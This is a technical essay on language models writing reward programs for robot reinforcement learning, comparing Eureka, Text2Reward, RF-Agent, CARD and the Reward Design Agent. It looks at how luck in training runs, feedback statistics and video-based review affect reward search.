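Song and colleagues needed 33 training runs for all nine tasks together, counting the first drafts, and did them on a laptop, while a single Eureka search uses 80 for one task. But the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of efficiency, since some of Eureka's involve pairs of five-fingered hands. The saving in waiting time is also smaller than the saving in computing, because Eureka can train its sixteen candidates at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the previous one. Repeated training is still a burden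 for later search methods. *RF-Agent* (2026), which uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible reward programs, lists it as a limitation.

Refining a single reward program is riskier when the first draft may be bad. If only one draft in ten is good, a single draft will usually be bad. Revision then has to fix it, but revisions tend to stay close to the original. For walking to a target, GPT-4 raised the weight on distance from 1 to 5 over four revisions and otherwise made only small changes. Success went from 0% to 10%, 73%, 80%, 80% and 85%. Perhaps a different kind of reward would have done better, but the human-written one reached only 80%, so the task may be hard for PPO at these settings.

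An unlucky seed can make a good reward program train badly. In Eureka, that program will probably lose to another candidate, and the search continues from there. With a single program, the poor result leads the model to rewrite code that may have been fine. A lucky seed can mislead either design, and in Song and colleagues' system, one lucky run above 95% ends the process.

The feedback text also matters more when there is only one program, because a wrong edit becomes the next starting point. Eureka can tolerate a wrong diagnosis because it tests sixteen edits and keeps the best. The report for ball pushing, for instance, gives the ball's distance from the hole but not the gripper's distance from the ball. GPT-4 could infer that the ball was hardly moving, but not whether the arm had ever reached it, which a person watching a video would see at once. Song and colleagues acknowledge that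 their measurements also can't capture qualities such as a robot's gait, and suggest human feedback for those cases.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because neither paper compared revision with asking GPT-4 for a new draft each time.

### Text2Reward as a later baseline

These results are from 2023 and used a language model that is now several generations old. Later papers still compare their methods with Text2Reward and generally report beating it. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its method against Text2Reward on three ManiSkill tasks: picking up a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. The new method needed less training experience in most settings.

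Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, report a bigger gap. In their method, the language model splits a task into subtasks and writes a function that measures progress through them. The policy earns a bonus for success and a reward for each increase in progress, using the form of shaping that Ng and colleagues showed leaves the best policy unchanged. On two long tasks, the method reached nearly 100%, while the baselines stayed below 15%. The baselines included Text2Reward and, apparently, the benchmarks' own expert-written rewards.

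Both comparisons leave out the human feedback. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* used Text2Reward's drafts with and without an example. Zhang and colleagues reused Text2Reward's published programs where they existed and generated new ones for the remaining tasks, but don't mention any feedback rounds. For the reused programs, the comparison is also between GPT-4 from March 2023 and the newer GPT-4o. The later papers have therefore beaten Text2Reward's first drafts, but they didn't test the feedback that was supposed to fix those drafts.

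Neither comparison includes the system by Song and colleagues, which *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes alongside Eureka as an early example of self-refinement. Later work on revising a single program has mostly tried to reduce the need for human involvement and repeated training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that getting good reward code usually requires both.

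## Does rewriting beat drawing more first drafts?

If a language model wrote 80 reward programs from the same prompt without seeing any training results, the best would probably be much better than a typical one. Eureka also tests 80 programs and returns the best, so its improvement over the first drafts could come mostly from the number of programs, with the rewriting adding little.

A rising curve doesn't show that rewriting beats drawing more first drafts. Ma and colleagues plot the score of the best program found so far, which can't fall unless a program's score changes. Suppose rewriting doesn't help, so each iteration amounts to sixteen fresh drafts, and quality follows a bell curve. The best program would then average 1.77 standard deviations above a typical draft after one iteration, 2.07 after two and 2.43 after five, so the curve would rise and then flatten without any benefit from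 rewriting.

### Thirty-two drafts at once

Ma and colleagues tested whether drawing more programs could explain Eureka's gains by running a version that never rewrites. It draws 32 first drafts, which takes as many training runs as two iterations of the normal search at 16 programs each. This version did worse than those two iterations on both benchmarks, Isaac Gym and Dexterity. They concluded that the evolutionary search is "indispensable" for Eureka's final performance.

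The result counts against the idea that rewriting helps just by producing more drafts, but one round of rewriting had a small gain to beat. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 16 to 32 drafts improves the best one by only 0.3 standard deviations.

The test also stops at two iterations, while the full search has five and would need a comparison with 80 first drafts. If the drafts' scores followed a bell curve, the extra drafts would add little and rewriting should win again. But scores on hard tasks probably don't, since most drafts may score zero and a rare one may work. If one draft in fifty works, the chance of getting at least one working draft is 28% with 16 drafts, 48% with 32, and 80% with 80, so a test with 32 drafts is weak evidence about such a task.

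Rewriting could beat fresh drafts even if GPT-4 learned nothing from the training figures, because a rewrite starts from a program that has already done well, and many small edits to a good program leave it good. Genetic programming also improves programs by editing ones that have done well, and its edits are random.

### How luck inflates the winner's score

Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, so its score combines quality and luck:

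*x* = *q* + *e*

Here *q* is the average task score the program would reach over many training runs, and *e* is this run's random deviation from *q*, which averages zero across runs.

Suppose first that all sixteen candidates are equally good and that luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of *s*. The search picks the highest score, and the largest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears, on average, 1.77*s* better than it is.

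The size of *s* depends heavily on the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, a paper about reusing components of reward programs, reran Eureka on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks and trained each final program with five seeds. On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to run, the scores averaged 12.35 with a standard deviation of 1.29. Sixteen programs of exactly this quality would produce a winner with an apparent score of about 14.6. On Lift Underarm, where two hands lift a pot, the average success rate was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so some seeds must have nearly solved the task while others failed almost completely. On Bottle Cap, the standard deviation was only 0.004, and a single run would be enough. (These figures come from long final runs, and the shorter runs of a search may vary more or less.)

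Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose quality and luck both have a standard deviation of *t*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *t*²), or about 1.41*t*, and the winner appears 1.77 × 1.41*t* = 2.5*t* above average. Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck, and its true quality is about 1.25*t* above average. Selecting on *q* directly would have found a program 1.77*t* above average, so luck both inflates the winner's score and makes the search select a worse program.

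More generally, the share of the lead that is real is

*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²),

where *t* is the spread of quality and *s* the spread of luck.

Running each candidate only once can still be a sensible use of computing time. If true quality and luck both have standard deviation *t*, the top scorer among sixteen candidates with one run each has a true quality 1.25*t* above the mean on average, compared with 1.16*t* for eight candidates with two runs each. Two runs each is better only when luck varies much more than quality. If luck has a standard deviation of 3*t*, the figures are 0.56*t* for sixteen candidates and 0.61*t* for eight.

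Luck makes comparisons between iterations treacherous, however. Suppose that in the second iteration the model returns sixteen exact copies of the first winner. Every copy gets a new training run, and the luckiest one wins. With quality and luck equally spread, the averages are:

| What the search trains | Winner appears above average by | Winner is above average by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 first drafts | 2.5*t* | 1.25*t* |
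| 16 first drafts, then 16 copies of the winner | 3.0*t* | 1.25*t* |
| 32 first drafts | 2.9*t* | 1.46*t* |
| 80 first drafts | 3.4*t* | 1.72*t* |

Copying raises the apparent score from 2.5*t* to 3.0*t* without improving anything. It even appears to beat drawing 32 first drafts, although the best of those drafts is actually better. A comparison like the one in *Eureka* is therefore reliable only if the winning reward functions from both methods are first tested in new training runs.

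### What retesting corrects

Retraining the winning reward with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, because luck in one training run doesn't carry over to the next. Ma and colleagues did this for their final rewards, and *RF-Agent* specifies that its five evaluation seeds differ from the ones used in the search. So the gains over human rewards in these papers are not simply lucky scores from the search.

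But retraining only the winner corrects its score without changing the choice, so a better program that came second because of an unlucky run would still be missed. Retesting several finalists can catch such a program. In the example above, giving the best four of the sixteen candidates five new runs each takes 20 more runs and raises the true quality of the final choice from 1.25*t* to about 1.5*t*. Picking the best of four retested programs also inflates the score a little, so a careful experimenter would train the chosen program once more before reporting a number.

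Retesting at the end also comes too late to save the training runs that went into rewriting an earlier lucky winner.

When Liu and colleagues removed parts of their system, the reduced versions often produced rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test. They suspect overfitting, but selecting rewards that scored well by luck would produce the same pattern. Training length may also play a role, because the search runs lasted 3,000 epochs (rounds of practice and updating) and the final runs lasted 20,000. A reward that speeds up early learning could win the search even if another would give better results after longer training.

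### Eureka's curves in a 2026 rerun

Liu and colleagues reran Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model than GPT-4, and kept the original five iterations of sixteen candidates. They plotted the best score within each iteration instead of the best so far, so their curves can go down.

Averaged over all 17 tasks, Eureka improved early and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute its early strength to the large number of samples, which is more or less the rival explanation. If every iteration were just sixteen fresh drafts, the curve would be flat from the start, so an early rise suggests that rewriting helped at first. But a modest rise is weak evidence, as the example with the copies shows. The levelling off is easier to interpret, because luck raises every later iteration by the same amount. On average, the later rewrites apparently did not build on one another.

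Rewriting seems to have hurt performance on one task, Catch Abreast, in which one robot hand has to throw an object to another beside it. Eureka's performance was strong in the first iteration and then fell sharply. Part of the fall could be luck, if the first winner had an unusually good run. But the second iteration's result is also the best of sixteen runs, so a sharp fall probably means that the rewrites were worse than the program they started from.

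Eureka continues from the best program of the current iteration, so after a weak second iteration, the third rewrites the best of that weaker batch. This can explain a slow recovery, but not the first drop, because the second iteration still had the strong program in its prompt. Liu and colleagues' own system goes back to its earlier material after a bad iteration.

Eureka nevertheless finished with the highest success rate of the three methods compared on Catch Abreast, at 0.72 against 0.66 for RF-Agent and 0.64 for MLREF. It also had the highest final score on Shadow Hand, the other task that Liu and colleagues single out for unstable curves. A later drop in scores doesn't affect a program that the search has already saved. But if no later iteration on Catch Abreast beat the first, Eureka returned a first draft, and the other 64 training runs produced nothing better.

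### More candidates per iteration

The Reward Design Agent, whose feedback comes from a model that watches the trained robot, offers a different kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per iteration on two hard tasks, plugging in a charger and moving a package with a humanoid robot. They averaged the results over three random seeds:

| Candidates per iteration | Training runs in five iterations | Success rate |
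|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 40 | 1.00 |

The first row is a system that refines a single program, and five rounds of refinement were rarely enough. The total amount of training grows in proportion to the width, so the search with eight candidates had eight times as many chances as the search with one. The trend is therefore weaker evidence for wide iterations than it looks. Lee and colleagues did not compare the eight-candidate search with a single program refined 40 times, which would be a fair test of width, or with 40 first drafts, which would be a fair test of rewriting.

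A rough calculation shows how much extra runs alone might raise the success rate. If every training run has the same independent chance of solving the task, and at least one of five runs succeeds 20% of the time, then at least one would succeed 36% of the time with ten runs, 59% with 20, and 83% with 40. The measured rates are higher, which might mean that wider iterations also supply better programs to rewrite. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference, because there are only two tasks and three seeds, and the success rates average over many episodes.

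Longer training could also explain some of the apparent benefit of rewriting here. The Reward Design Agent can start a new policy from the best policy of the previous iteration instead of from scratch, so later candidates may benefit from earlier training. The effect was probably small, since the success rate rose only from 0.50 to 0.55 when Lee and colleagues added this feature to Eureka on the same two tasks.

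### Comparisons with equal budgets

*RF-Agent* compares its tree search with Eureka and with Revolve, an earlier system that evolves a population of reward programs. Each method could test the same number of programs, 80 per task on Isaac Gym and up to 512 on the two-handed tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the average normalised scores on seven Isaac Gym tasks were 0.63 for Eureka, 0.67 for Revolve and 1.70 for RF-Agent. With the stronger GPT-4o, they were 2.00, 2.03 and 2.68.

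RF-Agent's lead suggests that it matters how a search produces its programs, since the three methods should have tied if only the number of programs mattered. Some of that lead may come from better first drafts, which would help even without a search. RF-Agent has the model write down a design idea before any code, and in a separate test, leaving out this step lowered the score by about a fifth on both tasks. The comparison has no version that draws only first drafts, so it can't separate the effect of better drafts from the effect of the search.

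One of RF-Agent's instructions is to write a program completely different from the existing ones, which is fairly close to requesting a new first draft. Removing it lowered performance by about 2% on two tasks, well within the variation between seeds. New ideas mid-search seem to have contributed little on those tasks, though the remaining instructions may have supplied enough variety.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares existing methods in a common framework, with matched feedback and equal training budgets. It finds that simple baselines are strong, and that combining a few simple design choices beats the earlier methods it evaluates. This is a reason to doubt that a search needs to be elaborate. But a simple baseline can still rewrite its programs, so strong results from one don't show that first drafts are enough.

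### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would give three versions of the search the same 80 training runs per task:

- 80 first drafts and no rewriting.
- 16 first drafts followed by four rounds of 16 rewrites, as in Eureka.
- The same rounds of rewriting, but with only the winning code in the prompt and no training figures.

Comparing the first two versions would show whether rewriting beats fresh drafts over a full search. The third would show whether the training figures matter or a good starting program is enough. All three would need the same backbone model, task descriptions and training length, and the finalists from each would need retesting with new seeds.

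The experimenters would also have to repeat each whole search, because a single search can start with unusually good drafts by chance, and retraining its winner doesn't correct for that. Ten repetitions of all three versions would take 2,400 training runs per task before any retesting. That is a lot of computation, but a few tasks might be enough if they included both easy ones and ones where most drafts fail.

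Ma and colleagues' existing runs could partly answer this question. Their five restarts produced 80 first drafts per task. They could retrain the best of those 80 and compare it with the result of one complete search, which also used 80 training runs. This would give only one comparison per task, but there are 29 tasks. If the two performed equally well, first drafts would be the better choice in practice, because all 80 can train at the same time.

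## How much do per-component training statistics help?

When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from Eureka's reward reflection, the average normalised score over the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. In this *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see its effect, the model still saw snapshots of *F* taken during training.

### What the 28.6% measures

Training directly on *F* scores 0 on the normalised scale. So if the 28.6% is a relative drop, as seems natural, the searches without component values lost a little more than a quarter of their gain over *F*.

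The main results in *Eureka* take the best of five restarts, while this ablation averages over them. Ma and colleagues preferred the average because it shows more clearly how the model's behaviour changes, but it can also make the effect look bigger. Suppose each restart either finds a good reward and scores 1, or fails and scores 0, and that 70% succeed with component values and 50% without. Removing the component values then lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.5, which happens to be a drop of 28.6%, but lowers the chance that at least one of five restarts succeeds only from 99.8% to 96.9%. The component values might therefore make little difference to somebody who runs five restarts, but somebody who runs a single search would fail noticeably more often without them.

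One extreme task could also distort an average over nine. Ma and colleagues don't mention applying their cap of 3 to the ablation scores, and one of their cabinet programs scored 11.98. If the other eight tasks scored 1.5 each, a fall from 11.98 to about 5.1 on the cabinet alone would produce the whole 28.6% drop. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because most tasks got worse, and those with many state variables got worse by more. The cabinet task has only 23 state variables, compared with 211 for the Shadow Hand.

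That pattern makes sense because a model given only *F* is more likely to change the wrong component when the reward has six components than when it has one or two.

The ablation may understate how much component values can help, because *F* is unusually informative on these nine tasks. For eight of them it is a graded measure, such as the humanoid's speed or the number of targets the hand reaches in a row, so the model can see partial progress without component values. On the two-handed Dexterity tasks, *F* mostly records success or failure, and on a hard task it may be zero throughout training.

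In the Kettle task, for example, success is zero throughout the log for the human-written reward, but the component values are much more informative. The sum of the distances from the right hand's five fingertips to the kettle's handle quickly settles at about 0.4. The same sum for the left hand and the bucket stays near 0.85. The component for bringing the spout to the bucket switches on only when both sums are below 0.7, so the left-hand sum keeps it off most of the time.

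The left hand may have learned to stay away, since switching that component on too early reduces the reward. The log can't confirm this because every value is an average over many simulated copies of the environment. But somebody debugging the reward can use the log to find a specific place to look, which they couldn't do with ten zeros.

### Three flat curves

Component values help only if the model interprets them correctly. Eureka's rule is to rescale, rewrite or drop a flat component, on the assumption that the agent cannot optimise it. But a flat curve can have other causes, and in some of those cases the component should be left alone.

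Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup to a shelf. Here are three components it might train on, all with invented numbers, and each of them logs 0.99 at every snapshot:

| Component | What happens during training | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.01*d*), where *d* is the gripper's distance from the cup in metres | The gripper gets closer, from 1.2 metres to 0.6, but the value moves only from 0.988 to 0.994 | Sharpen it: exp(−3*d*) would rise from 0.03 to 0.17 |
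| exp(−0.01*b*), where *b* is the shelf's distance from the arm's base in metres | Nothing, because the shelf and the base are both bolted down 1 metre apart | Remove it |
| exp(−2*θ*²), where *θ* is the cup's tilt in radians | The cup stays within about 4 degrees of upright, first on the table and later in the gripper | Keep it |

The gripper component is saturated, so close to its maximum that real progress barely changes it. The agent has no influence on the shelf component. The tilt component is flat because it works. A tilt of 45 degrees would cut it to 0.29, so the agent avoids tilting the cup. Three rows of 0.99 alone don't give a language model enough information to distinguish these cases, and if it discards the tilt component, the next policy may spill the drink.

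In Eureka, a few of the other fifteen rewrites will probably keep the component, which provides some protection. But the search chooses between programs only by *F*. If *F* counts cups that reach the shelf, full or empty, a program without the tilt component may well win. The next prompt contains only the winning program and its log, so the model would have no sign that the tilt component had existed.

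Even the useless shelf component can do harm. It gives the arm a reward of 0.99 per step for doing nothing, so if delivering the cup ends the episode, the arm may get more total reward by waiting.

A component can also stay flat because a different component penalizes further progress, as may have happened with the left hand's distance in the Kettle log. Rewriting the distance component wouldn't fix that. The Shadow Hand's rotation component probably stayed flat because each success brought a new target.

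A component that stays at zero is also hard to interpret. In an early iteration on the humanoid task, GPT-4 discarded a component called `track_reward` because all its logged values were 0. It may well have been useless, but the log rounds to two decimal places. A component like exp(−20*d*) is logged as 0.00 at a distance *d* of 0.3, although its value is 0.0025 and a gentler slope might make it useful. A bonus for finishing the task also stays at zero until the first success.

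### The humanoid's posture

GPT-4 later rebalanced the speed and height components of the program that replaced `track_reward`. The height component, which GPT-4 called posture, stayed between 3.25 and 3.31 over the ten snapshots, while the speed component rose from 1.05 to 204. GPT-4 concluded that posture had "little impact on the learning process".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the log gives values per step, while the agent maximises their sum over an episode. Episodes grew from 32 steps on average to 136, so the posture component contributed about 104 per episode at the start and 446 at the end, ignoring discounting. It also made up three quarters of the total reward at the first snapshot, so staying upright longer was probably the easiest way for the untrained humanoid to increase its reward. If an episode ends when the humanoid falls, as the short early episodes suggest,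 the log contains only steps on which it was still roughly upright, and the posture value could hardly have changed, whatever effect the component had on training.

GPT-4 tried to fix the component by dividing the height by 10, but this made the component even flatter. The difference in reward between a torso at 1.2 metres and one at 0.8 fell from 1.09 to 0.04. If the humanoid kept running at the same height, the next log would show 1.13 at every snapshot, and under the same rule GPT-4 should again change or drop the component.

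The edit still made posture more important relative to speed, because GPT-4 damped the speed component far more. Before the edit, for a humanoid running at 5 metres per second, 10 centimetres of extra height earned as much reward as 0.002 metres per second of extra speed. After the edit, it earned as much as about 0.02 metres per second. The edit therefore improved the balance between the two components, as intended, even though GPT-4 misread one of the curves.

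The speed component shows the opposite problem. It may have taught the humanoid to run, but its steep rise doesn't prove that. *F* also measures speed on this task, so the component would rise under any reward that gets the humanoid running. It would climb along with *F* even if its weight were zero and it were only logged while the humanoid trained on another such reward. Liu and colleagues base part of each component's weight on how closely its values track performance during training, so a component could gain weight in their method just because it rises as performance improves.

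Measuring what a component contributes requires removing it, retraining, and comparing the results. For a program with five components and five seeds per version, this takes 30 training runs, including five with the full program. A full Eureka search uses 80 runs, so this is more than a third as many.

### Checking a reward against recorded attempts

Running the reward program on existing *rollouts* can tell the three flat components apart without further training. The shelf component gives 0.99 in every rollout. The tilt component gives 0.99 when the arm carries the cup upright and far less when the cup spills, so it distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

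CARD, the framework by Sun and colleagues, applies this idea to whole reward programs. Its Coder has a language model write the program and verifies that the code works. Its Evaluator produces feedback for the next version. This can include process feedback on the course of training, trajectory feedback on recorded rollouts, and preference feedback, which is CARD's biggest difference from Eureka.

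Preference feedback comes from a test called Trajectory Preference Evaluation. The Evaluator checks whether the new program gives better rollouts a higher total reward than worse ones:

*G*(better rollout) > *G*(worse rollout)

where *G* is the sum of rewards over the rollout. If the program fails this test, it goes back to the Coder with that feedback and no policy trains on it.

Suppose a reward for the arm gives 1 for every step with the cup within 10 centimetres of its place on the shelf, and 20 for putting it down, which ends the episode. In a failed rollout, the arm holds the cup near the shelf for 80 steps and never lets go. In a successful one, it spends 15 steps there and puts the cup down. The failure scores 80 and the success 35, so the program fails the test. Raising the bonus from 20 to 100 gives the success 115 and fixes the ranking. With Eureka's feedback, the fault would show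 up only after a training run, as a high value for the distance component beside a low *F*, and the model would have to infer the connection.

A reward can rank rollouts correctly and still train poorly. The sparse reward, for example, always ranks successes above failures but can be nearly useless for learning. The test also needs rollouts of different quality, which may not exist for a task where every policy so far has failed completely. If the new reward encourages a form of cheating that no earlier policy tried, the stored rollouts won't reveal it.

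The test could also reject a reward that would have trained well. For example, Eureka's first program for the Shadow Hand gives more reward for holding the object just short of its target than for reaching one target after another. If a stored rollout had shown this holding behavior, the program would have failed the comparison, even though the policy trained with it reached nine targets in a row. A ranking test therefore works best as a filter for obvious mistakes, with the final decision based on training results.

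### Do the figures help, or the advice?

Eureka's prompt includes three rules for interpreting the training statistics alongside the statistics themselves. Ma and colleagues describe the reduced prompt as containing only the snapshots of *F*, so the rules for reading component values may have been removed along with the values. If so, part of the 28.6% could come from losing the useful advice in those rules.

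*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated figures from advice more directly. It mainly used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one reward program, an agent trained on it for a 500-episode trial, and the model revised the program up to three times before the full 3,000-episode training run.

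Wang and colleagues' feedback gives the success rate and the average total reward, but no component curves. Simple rules turn these two numbers into a diagnosis. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the feedback includes a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. They call this *reward flooding*. The two most common faults in the first drafts were reward flooding and misunderstanding what the environment's variables mean. If success and reward are both below 0.1, the feedback includes a warning that the reward may be too weak to guide the agent.

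With this procedure, the agent solved KeyCorridor, a task set in a corridor with a locked door, 86.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for single drafts. The results varied a lot between seeds. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the feedback, because the single drafts came from a shorter prompt that lacked the list of typical faults.

Wang and colleagues ran several controls. Performance dropped sharply when the model received only the figures and a request to try again. It recovered much of that drop when the model received the same list of typical faults for every program. So a large part of the benefit came from telling the model about common faults in reward programs, and less from diagnosing the specific program.

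Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. The models were given the full description of the environment and the same list of faults for both single drafts and revisions, but only for revisions were they also given the previous code, the training figures and the diagnosis. The effect differed by model and task, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. With ten seeds per comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit on a task as variable as KeyCorridor, so the result doesn't prove that training feedback is useless.

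| Experiment | What the model lost | What it kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, nine Isaac Gym tasks | Component values, and apparently episode lengths | Snapshots of *F* | Average normalised score down 28.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, MiniGrid | List of faults and diagnosis | Training figures | Large drop |
| Wang and colleagues, MiniGrid | Diagnosis of the current program | Fixed list of faults | Much of that drop recovered |
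| Wang and colleagues, two tasks with three models | All feedback from training | Description of the environment, fixed list of faults | Mixed, with no significant difference |

These results are compatible. A grid world with a key and a door needs a few well-chosen bonuses, and the model may need only a general warning about bonuses that accumulate to get them right. But no general warning would let it determine whether a robot hand needs a rotation coefficient of 20 or 30. Ma and colleagues also used a much older model, which may have depended more on the statistics. Liu and colleagues' version without reflection removed the model's written analysis of the training but kept the raw statistics.

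Variation among the first drafts may explain why feedback made so little difference in the stricter comparison. On an 8×8 grid with a key and a door, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between reward programs and 0.3 between training seeds. The standard deviation of a success rate can't be much more than 50 points, so most programs must have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. If every program were a complete success or a complete failure, a standard deviation of 47.5 points would mean that about one third or two thirds of them worked. Four independent drafts would then include a working one 81% or 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues did find that using four model calls on a population of programs was competitive with revising one program, with the same number of training episodes.

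Their diagnosis also failed on two running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no success criterion, so a rule that looks for high reward with low success can flag a good program. The model then revised the program to fix a fault that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues replaced the success rate with the trend in the agent's total reward, which removed this source of false alarms but didn't reliably improve results.

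Eureka's rule about flat components carries a similar risk, because it states one possible cause as a fact. The prompt could instead list several causes, including that the component is already working as intended, and ask the model to check the code before choosing one. This change would be easy to test, and a fixed list of faults helped a lot in MiniGrid.

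## Does examining the agent's behaviour help more than statistics?

Statistics on reward components record how much reward a policy collected, but not how it moved. Lee and colleagues argue that very different failures can therefore look the same in Eureka's feedback. Suppose a humanoid robot has to push a package to a goal with its hands. One policy does this, a second leans on the package with its chest, and a third kicks it. Each time, the package reaches the goal, *F* records a success, and the component for the package's distance from the goal rises. These figures alone give a language model no reason to change the reward, but a person watching a video would see the problem at once. Narin (2024) had already objected in *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* that searches like Eureka overlook images and video.

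A reward component for hand contact would distinguish the three policies, but only if the model included one. Even then, averaging it over an episode can hide the fault. In one rollout from Lee and colleagues, the hand-contact component was mostly between 0.14 and 0.32 while the robot pushed the package, and between about 0.44 and 0.53 later, when the robot stood still. The average over both periods makes the robot's hands look better placed than they were during the push.

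### How the Reward Design Agent works

The Reward Design Agent examines rollouts with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 both for this and for writing the reward programs. A search runs for five iterations:

1. The model receives the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
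2. It writes four or eight reward programs, with components for each subtask.
3. A policy trains on each program.
4. The model examines three rollouts of each policy. For every subtask it describes what the robot did and gives a score of 1 (success), 0.5 (partial success) or 0 (failure).
5. It summarises the recurring failures. The candidate with the highest average score wins the iteration.
6. The model may reword one subtask, the one that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour.
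7. It writes new versions of the winning program, each with one modification aimed at the main failures, and the search returns to step 3.

Besides images, the model receives the value of every reward component at each recorded step, and the prompt includes an instruction to cite these values as evidence. Even without the images, the values add information that Eureka's reward reflection lacks, because they show how a component changed within a single episode rather than over the course of training.

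### Pushing with both hands

In the package task, GPT-5 split the instruction into seven subtasks, the third of which was to place both hands on the rear face of the box. One trained policy leaned its upper body against the box instead. GPT-5 gave the subtask 0.5, noted that the hand contact was weak and uneven, and concluded that the rewards for moving the box had overshadowed the reward for touching it. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. Then it changed the code so that forward motion counts only in proportion to

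min(*left*, *right*),

where *left* and *right* are contact scores between 0 and 1 for the two hands. The minimum matters here. A robot with one hand perfectly placed and the other in the air would get 0.5 from an average, but 0 from the minimum. GPT-5 applied the same factor to the reward for getting the box closer to its goal, so pushing with the chest no longer paid.

That is a sensible repair, and the component statistics alone would probably not have led to it. But the code is less exact than its description. Its contact score measures how close each hand is to the middle of the rear face, not whether it touches the box, so hands that are close together can score higher than hands that touch. Two hands on the face 40 centimetres apart score about 0.36, while two hands 10 centimetres apart and 5 centimetres short of the box score about 0.7.

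The same rollout has a second fault, which the description doesn't explain. The box came to rest near its goal around step 312 and stayed there until the episode ran out at step 499, without ever counting as delivered. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement, but the cause may be the reward function, which a video doesn't show. A successful delivery ends the episode, so the robot stops collecting reward. In the first draft printed for this task, delivery earns a single bonus of 8, while a robot leaning on a box just outside the limit would collect roughly 0.4 per step. At the discount factor of 0.98 used for these tasks, another 190 steps of that are worth about 20, so under that program stopping short earns more than delivering. The component names in the log differ from those in the draft, so this policy trained on some other program, which may have had a larger bonus.

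The other printed example, in which a robot arm has to plug in a charger, raises doubts about the link between description and edit. GPT-5's analysis describes the arm carrying the charger to the socket and hovering there. Its revision notes describe the arm holding the charger in the air without bringing it to the socket. They attribute this to a coefficient of 200 in the distance component and lower it to 20, but the printed first draft already used 20. The pieces probably come from different candidates, and if so, they can't show whether the description led to the edit. The new code does contain a component that fits the hovering, though the notes don't mention it. This component is exp(−*d*/0.01), where *d* is the charger's distance in metres from its final position. It rises from 0.14 at 2 centimetres to 0.61 at 5 millimetres, which is close enough to count as plugged in.

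### The comparison with Eureka

Lee and colleagues compared the two systems on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, which tests whole-body control of a simulated humanoid. Their version of Eureka also used GPT-5, with the same instructions, number of candidates and amount of training. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure *alignment*, meaning how well the behaviour follows the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the final policies from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

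| Benchmark | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| HumanoidBench | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

For the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the paper's text gives 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success. The table uses the figure's values instead because they match the averages of the individual task results, 0.16 and 0.05. The human-written rewards do badly by either set of values.

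The Reward Design Agent's higher average success rate on ManiSkill comes from the charger task, where it succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. Without that task, Eureka would be slightly ahead, at 95% against 92%. Each task was run with only three random seeds, so one failed seed lowers a method's success rate on that task by 33 percentage points, and neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

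The four HumanoidBench tasks vary a lot:

| Task | Alignment: Reward Design Agent | Alignment: Eureka | Success: Reward Design Agent | Success: Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The package delivery task is the best evidence that examining behaviour helps. Eureka and the Reward Design Agent both deliver the package almost every time, but Eureka's robot throws it. The Reward Design Agent had the same problem at first, reaching full success early in the search when its alignment was still about 0.30. A search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve at that point, but the later iterations raised alignment to 0.68. The project page for *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026)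 calls the Reward Design Agent the only method to solve package delivery, which is true only if solving the task includes following the instruction about how to push.

### How far to trust the alignment score

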